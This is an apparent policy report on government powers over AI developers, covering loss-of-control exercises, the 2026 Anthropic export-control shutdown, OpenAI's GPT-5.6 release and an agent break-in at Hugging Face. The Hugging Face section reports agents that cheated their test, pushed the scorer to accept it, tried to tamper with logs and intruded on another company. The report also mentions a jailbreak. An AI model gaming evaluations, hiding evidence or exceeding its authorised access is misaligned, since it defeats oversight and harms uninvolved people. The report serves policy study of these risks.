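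*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are also privately preparing for the political aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Much of their effort goes into educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws politicians would consider afterwards. OpenAI says its exercises do not treat any scenario as inevitable. If the companies prepare more thoroughly than the government, the most complete proposals available to officials in an emergency could come from the industry they are trying to control.

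### How the script shapes the result

Exercises are good at revealing missing information and unclear authority. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It exposed confusion over who was in charge and shortages of medical supplies. Both problems reappeared when COVID-19 arrived the following year because the government had not fixed them. RAND's findings that experts and shutdown plans were missing are similar, and they deserve the most weight because they depend least on how players imagine they would behave.

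Predicting decisions from these exercises is harder, because players risk nothing by recommending a confrontation with China and know the meeting will end after two hours. They also only advise. The president, who would make the decision, is not in the room, and neither are the company's lawyers or a judge. The format assumes an orderly meeting of the principals, but in late 2026 Clayton's task force might want to run the response instead.

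RAND's exercises are scripted, which limits what anyone can learn from them. The second turn is written beforehand, so a group that isolates every suspect data centre in the first turn still faces rogue agents in the second. Nobody plays the AI or adapts its strategy to the group's decisions. Even with a live opponent, organisers can be reluctant to accept an awkward result. In the Pentagon's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack, and the organisers refloated them and restricted what his side could do. A superintelligent opponent would be even harder to represent, since no human player could come up with its best moves.

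RAND is open about some of this. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control, and Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND also planned further runs that would give players some of the abilities earlier groups lacked, such as rapid attribution. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether a new ability changes the players' advice, which would be much more informative than a list of what players wanted.

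Players may also take these dangers more seriously than their colleagues do, since RAND sought out policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. But concern extends beyond RAND's invitees. In a survey reported by DiMolfetta (2026) for the news site Nextgov/FCW, dozens of serving and former officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents work or have worked for the Defense Department. The survey shows that many security officials would take a warning seriously, but not what they would do about it.

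Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects more broadly that disaster scenarios about cyberattacks have followed the same script for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics and Washington acts only afterward, and that journalists then treat the scenarios as evidence of the threat. The point about panic applies to Robot Insurgency, where some players worried about keeping the public calm. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that people help one another and rarely panic, so officials who withheld a warning for fear of panic could lose help they needed from the public. Lawson's objection is weaker against the exercises' practical findings, because a missing shutdown plan is a problem even if catastrophe is unlikely.

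An exercise closer to the test case would put the company's executives in a separate room, with their own lawyers and information about the system. The executives could decide whether to tell the government anything, and the officials would start the game without knowing there was a crisis.

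## What did the US government do when private models alarmed it in 2026?

Private AI models alarmed American officials three times in the summer of 2026. In June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline for more than two weeks, and the White House then persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and the federal government did much less in response.

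### What officials knew about Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws the model found within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

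The company was already discussing the model's hacking abilities with federal officials. The NSA and CAISI had access to the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the response, largely because of the danger to the financial system.

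Officials then clashed with Anthropic over who else should have the model. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. By early June, before Anthropic had released the model that set off the crisis, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

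### The shutdown of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Friday then went roughly as follows:

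- **Early in the day**, by an official's account, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.
- **At 1 pm**, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat that it did not describe.
- **At 5:21 pm** Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
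- **By about 10 pm** both models were offline worldwide.

Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee in San Francisco, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for Americans too.

The two sides still disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes several tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replies that officials gave the company no details and that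 it never refused to fix anything.

### How good was the evidence?

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no such threat because none passed the bar that Mythos had set.

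Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

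The company's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code, so a Chinese spy would not have needed Fable for it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

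Officials had a better argument than the one they made publicly. Fable contained most of what made Mythos dangerous, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a much broader jailbreak, so a small failure within two days of release could reasonably have worried them. This was a reason to pause Fable, but the letter also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. The dispute over the partner list may explain Mythos 5's inclusion better than the jailbreak does.

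It is also unclear who in the government checked Amazon's findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were CAISI's job and that nobody had needed to consult other departments. If CAISI did examine the jailbreak after Jassy's call, it had about a day to do so. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

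### Why the legal basis was new

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

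Both grounds apply only if something is exported. Earlier AI rules dealt with chips and model weights, which people can ship or copy. Fable's users only sent it requests over the internet and received answers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would have let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power. Treating the model itself as controlled technology was also new.

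The letter's licence requirement covered every foreigner in the world, while the military intelligence rule concerns only particular countries. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". In the department's favour, Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the export regulations give the department substantial flexibility, and that officials increasingly see access to an advanced model as a transfer of strategic value. A foreign hacker with remote access to Mythos would not need its weights to use it.

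Members of both parties wanted an explanation. On 18 June four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 act, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

One customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, among other laws. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore ended without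 a ruling on whether the department can issue such an order again, and Anthropic never sued over the letter.

### The deal that ended the controls

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. The government then gave way in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, while Fable stayed offline. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

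Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal. On the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

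Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It works more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company also made promises that probably mattered more to the government. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials access before broad release, assign its own staff to help them and supply computing power for their tests. Executive Order 14409 had made early access voluntary, but four weeks later Anthropic promised it in order to keep its products on the market.

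Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed the sale. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over a supply chain risk designation, which a judge ruled illegal in August, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. HSF Kramer (2026) concludes that cooperation may get companies faster and better results than litigation. That is sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, the courts will never decide what the department may do.

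### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. It had not planned to restrict the launch, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) traces the White House's request for the restriction to concerns in its offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

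This time officials acted before the release and on different evidence. No jailbreak had been reported, but OpenAI had shown them its plans and the model's abilities, which it summarised in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in two web browser projects, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. It roughly matched Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while writing about a third as much text. Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and Sol was arguably such a model.

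*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and officials responded with feedback. Nobody published the criteria. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement as a short-term step but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders.

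CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the model's general release, and OpenAI released it the next day, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official denied that the administration had given approval, saying "no such permission is required or granted".

That was probably right as a matter of law, but OpenAI had just watched the government take down a competitor's best models in an evening. At the House hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model whose developer did not take the voluntary route. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Because the request had a credible threat behind it, OpenAI's agreement doesn't show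 how companies would respond to a purely voluntary process.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's systems came under attack on 11 July, two days after GPT-5.6's general release. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted detection (Al Jazeera, *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. At least one was still unreleased.

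Three outside researchers, two at METR and one at the research organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents reasoned and worked together. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, but they say that, apart from redactions noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

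OpenAI published its own technical report in August. CyberScoop reports that the company called the break-in as much a failure of alignment (the agents pursued aims their developers had not intended) as of security. The behaviour behind it had begun more than two months earlier, well before CAISI resolved its last questions about GPT-5.6. A pre-release review examines the product that customers will receive, so it had little chance of revealing what agents were doing in the company's research systems. Such a review would have the same limitation in the test case, where the system operates entirely inside the company.

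The federal response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was slow and scattered. The FBI had received a report of it and the White House was following the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed members of Congress. He was also in Washington that month to push for the quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials warned that ageing government computers and contractors' networks could give agents a similar way in.

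Commerce does not appear to have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Two models went offline within about a day over a jailbreak that had harmed nobody, while the break-in at Hugging Face led mainly to questions. One reason may be that export controls fitted the break-in even less well than the jailbreak. The department could stop foreigners from using Fable, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for OpenAI. Politics may also have contributed, since Anthropic was in an open feud with the administration and OpenAI was not.

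California went further, but took about four months. Its attorney general investigated OpenAI and sued the company on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The case came far too late to contain the agents involved, but it could eventually give other developers a reason to watch theirs more closely.

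### Speed, tools, secrecy and bargaining

| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the alarm | Amazon and at least five other companies | OpenAI's preview for officials | Hugging Face's own detection |
| Who acted | Commerce Secretary, after calls involving the Treasury and White House | Two White House offices, then CAISI | The FBI and Congress, then California |
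| Main tool | Export licence requirement | Request backed by an implied threat | Questions and a state lawsuit |
| Time | About a day to impose, 18 days to lift | 13 days of limited access | About four months from attack to lawsuit |

The government moved fastest when one official could act without anyone else's agreement. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but an is-informed letter does not require their approval. That speed left little time to check Amazon's report. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the department acted before the classified testing process in the June order could have started. If the government had already agreed on a threshold and a test, it might have taken a few days longer but made a decision it could defend.

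Officials also depended heavily on companies for information. The NSA and CAISI had worked with Mythos since the spring, but Amazon's call led to the letter. Amazon had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem. The next such call might come from a rival that would gain from a shutdown, and officials would need to test its claim themselves before acting.

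Most of the bargaining took place in private. The government dealt with one company at a time by letter, phone and unpublished customer lists, and the full terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. The public learned of the June letter quickly because hundreds of millions of people suddenly lost access to Fable. In the test case, nobody outside the company uses the system, so a similar letter could stay secret for much longer.

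The government and Anthropic depended on each other, so neither could dictate the outcome. The government could keep Anthropic's products off the market, but it needed Anthropic's engineers to build the new safeguard, and federal agencies were among the first users to regain access to Mythos 5. A government and a developer would probably depend on each other more if the system were superintelligent, because officials would want to use it for defence and would understand it less.

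### How far the cases apply to the test case

None of these models was superintelligent. When officials worried about Fable, outsiders could run the same requests on older models and see similar results. A superintelligent system would have no comparable model, and examiners might not recognise its most dangerous work. The 13 days that CAISI and OpenAI needed for GPT-5.6 are therefore a poor guide to how long a useful assessment of such a system would take.

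The June letter would also have less effect on a system that only staff use. Anthropic shut down Fable because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign, but an employer knows its employees' nationalities. The company in the test case could exclude only its foreign researchers. This might slow its work badly, since AI companies employ many people from abroad. The system would keep running, though, perhaps with fewer of the people best able to notice problems.

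Neither company defied a binding order. Anthropic resisted the first requests to withdraw Fable but took both models down within five hours of receiving the letter, and OpenAI accepted a limited release that it disliked. Officials never had to decide how to respond to an executive who ignored such a letter, or to a system that obstructed a company trying to obey one. OpenAI's agents had days to act at Hugging Face, even though the company would presumably have stopped them if it had known what they were doing.

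The government could also recover from a mistake. If it was wrong to impose the controls on Fable, Anthropic and its customers lost 18 days, and Lutnick could reimpose the controls if lifting them was the mistake. Officials dealing with a superintelligent system might not get a second attempt, because a deceptive system left running during 18 days of negotiation could use that time to design its successor.

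## Which laws would let a government restrain or commandeer the firm?

American law gives the government strong powers to make a company serve it ahead of other customers and to stop others from buying the company's products. It has much weaker powers to make a company switch off a system, and in peacetime it has almost no power to take the company's computers. Congress wrote most of these laws with steel, telephone lines and foreign enemies in mind, so officials in the test case would have to argue by analogy that the laws apply to AI.

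| Effect | Law | Trigger | Past use | Weak point in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | The president proclaims a war or threat of war | Franklin Roosevelt put radio and wire services under a wartime board | No court has decided whether an AI data centre is a wire communication facility |
| Stop the system | Search warrant | Probable cause of a crime | Everyday police work | Training a powerful model is not a crime |
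| Direct the company's work | Defense Production Act, priority orders | The government finds an order necessary for national defence | Routine military buying | The company does not sell the system |
| Direct the company's work, or stop it | Defense Production Act, allocation | A similar finding | Rationing of metals in the Korean War | Courts have hardly tested it |
| Cut off customers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Sanctions | The threat is mostly domestic |
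| Cut off customers | Two supply chain risk laws | A finding that a supplier could sabotage or manipulate a sensitive system | Anthropic, 2026 | The system has no outside users |
| Cut off customers | Export controls | An export, including access by foreigners | Anthropic, 2026 | American staff could keep using the system |
| Cut off customers | Contract terms | The company signs a government contract | Most federal purchases | The company can turn the business down |
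| Take property | Selective Service Act, section 18 | A company refuses an order for articles that Congress authorised only for the armed forces | A similar law in the Second World War | A general-purpose model is hardly such an article |
| Take property | Condemnation | A statute authorises the purchase | Land for roads and bases | The usual statutes cover land, not model weights |

None of these laws clearly lets an official order a company to switch off a dangerous model. If the president tried to create that power by decree, courts would probably block it quickly. According to Just Security, they would likely do the same to a compulsory permit scheme.

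### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a general power over the company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Title I of the act contains two kinds of power. A priority order requires a company to supply the government before its other customers, and agencies regularly use such orders to buy software as well as weapons. The president can also make companies accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government has rarely used the allocation power except to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

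In the test case, the government could easily issue a priority order, but it would not achieve much. The order could put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for the company's public models, but the superintelligent system is not for sale, so it has no customers for the Pentagon to move ahead of.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use the act to make a company supply something it does not sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress should have said so clearly and did not. Commerce Department regulations also let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. Courts might side with Baker under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from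 Congress before an agency can claim a vast power.

Rozenshtein applies this to two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions on use, the breadth of the allocation power would slightly favour the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, the demand would look much more like one for a new product, and it might also violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to express values it rejects.

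The system in the test case falls somewhere between the two. The government would argue that it is the latest version of a service the company already sells. The company would reply that no customer has bought the system and that the company has not built the safeguards outside users would need. The company's argument is probably slightly stronger.

The allocation power might also let officials stop the system. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to stop producing something or to use its facilities for another purpose. Officials could order the operators of the data centres that run the system to use them for other defence work for a month. A judge might well question whether idling the country's most capable AI promotes national defence. Still, this may be the best available way to shut the system down quickly,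 because the order would apply at once and wilful disobedience is a crime. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but executives could also go to prison for up to a year.

The Defense Production Act is very probably in force, although it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers extended it to that date after it lapsed in autumn 2025. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, also from the service, describes a House bill that would extend it for five more years.

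The administration kept using the act after the deadline. On 8 October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. Two weeks later the president invoked the act to increase oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. A subsidy is not a compulsory order, so a company's lawyers would still check whether Title I was in force. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot sign new contracts with priority ratings during a lapse, though they can arguably place new orders under some existing ones.

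### Emergency powers over money and networks

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency and block transactions in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The company in the test case probably has foreign investors, customers and staff, so an order blocking dealings with them could seriously damage it. But the emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from outside the United States. A Chinese attempt to steal the weights would qualify much more easily than the chance that the system is deceiving its American operators.

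Courts have become less willing to read this law broadly. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the law protects the exchange of information across borders. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein notes that it relied on the major questions doctrine. The law still clearly supports ordinary sanctions on foreign governments, but it would be a weak basis for an order that used a few foreign shareholders as a reason to shut down an American company.

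Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close or take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Nobody has used it against the internet. The government could argue that a data centre is part of the network, or avoid that argument by ordering telecommunications companies to disconnect the building. Disconnection would make theft and escape harder, but the system could still run for anyone inside.

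### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most thorough recent attempt to coerce an American AI company began as a disagreement over a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the company held one of the department's July 2025 AI contracts. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use its model Claude "for all lawful uses".

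Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable to choose targets without human control, and it argued that existing surveillance law did not account for how much AI could learn about people from their data. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use.

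Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to it. Rozenshtein thought at the time that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

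It did not change Anthropic's behaviour. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memorandum had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

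Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

- **Section 3252**, a defence procurement law, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged this designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.
- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018** has a broader definition that covers manipulation by "any person". Congress sent challenges under this law directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

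The Pentagon argued that depending on Anthropic was risky because the company shapes how Claude behaves. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a vendor creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

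Anthropic replied that it had been open about its limits and had no way to enforce them. It could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to the operation, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Lin accepted almost all of this. She blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that they broke the procurement law, denied Anthropic due process and punished it for its public criticism. She noted that the government was still discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. She also found that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers had already retreated from that ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department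 of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could still use Claude for other work.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to alter installed models did not reassure the majority, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would train them. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

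Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception rather than a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, also criticises the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

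Henderson's reading seems closer to what Congress was worried about. The majority's concern is also reasonable, because an army that relies on a model needs to know how its next version will behave. But the Pentagon could have met that need by choosing another vendor, as Lin said it was free to do.

The broader designation was still in effect at the end of November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.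 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too.

The administration has meanwhile turned its position into general policy through a rule in NSPM-11 on ending contracts with uncooperative suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that agencies can end a contract "for default or for convenience", so they need not prove that the supplier broke it.

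The designation was costly for Anthropic but not very effective at coercing it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, yet it kept both restrictions. In the test case, the same step would hurt sales of the company's older models while the new system kept running. It would also alienate the supplier whose system officials most needed to understand.

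### Taking the system

President Truman tried the most direct approach in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, relying on his constitutional powers rather than a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Lawyers now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

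- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest.
- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events.
- **Congress has opposed it, openly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such disputes. A priority order for a product that the company already sells would fall in the first. If the president seized the servers, government lawyers would probably argue that the seizure fell in the zone of twilight, since no law mentions superintelligent systems. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the government's power to requisition property under Title II of the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. The company would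 cite that as evidence that Congress opposed seizure. An expired power is weaker evidence of opposition than a vote against seizure, but it would help the company considerably.

The company would probably need to base its case on the limits of particular statutes as well as on *Youngstown*. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, three D.C. Circuit panels have recently refused to hear separate constitutional claims that a president exceeded a power Congress had granted. Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim also failed before Lin, though she ruled for the company on most other points.

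President Wilson's takeover of the railways in December 1917 had a much firmer legal basis. The country was at war, and a 1916 law let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. Congress soon guaranteed the owners an income based on their earnings before the takeover. Existing managers and workers mostly stayed, and the owners got the railways back in March 1920. The 1916 power survives in current law, but only for transport. The takeover was also easier in practice, because a railway cannot be copied and the government had plenty of people who knew how to run one.

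Even a lawful seizure could be extremely expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for property taken for public use, which normally means its market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government might have to pay for a copy of the weights even if it left the originals with the company. For a leading developer, the bill could exceed a trillion dollars. The company could claim the money afterwards, perhaps years later, but payment would not make an unauthorised seizure lawful.

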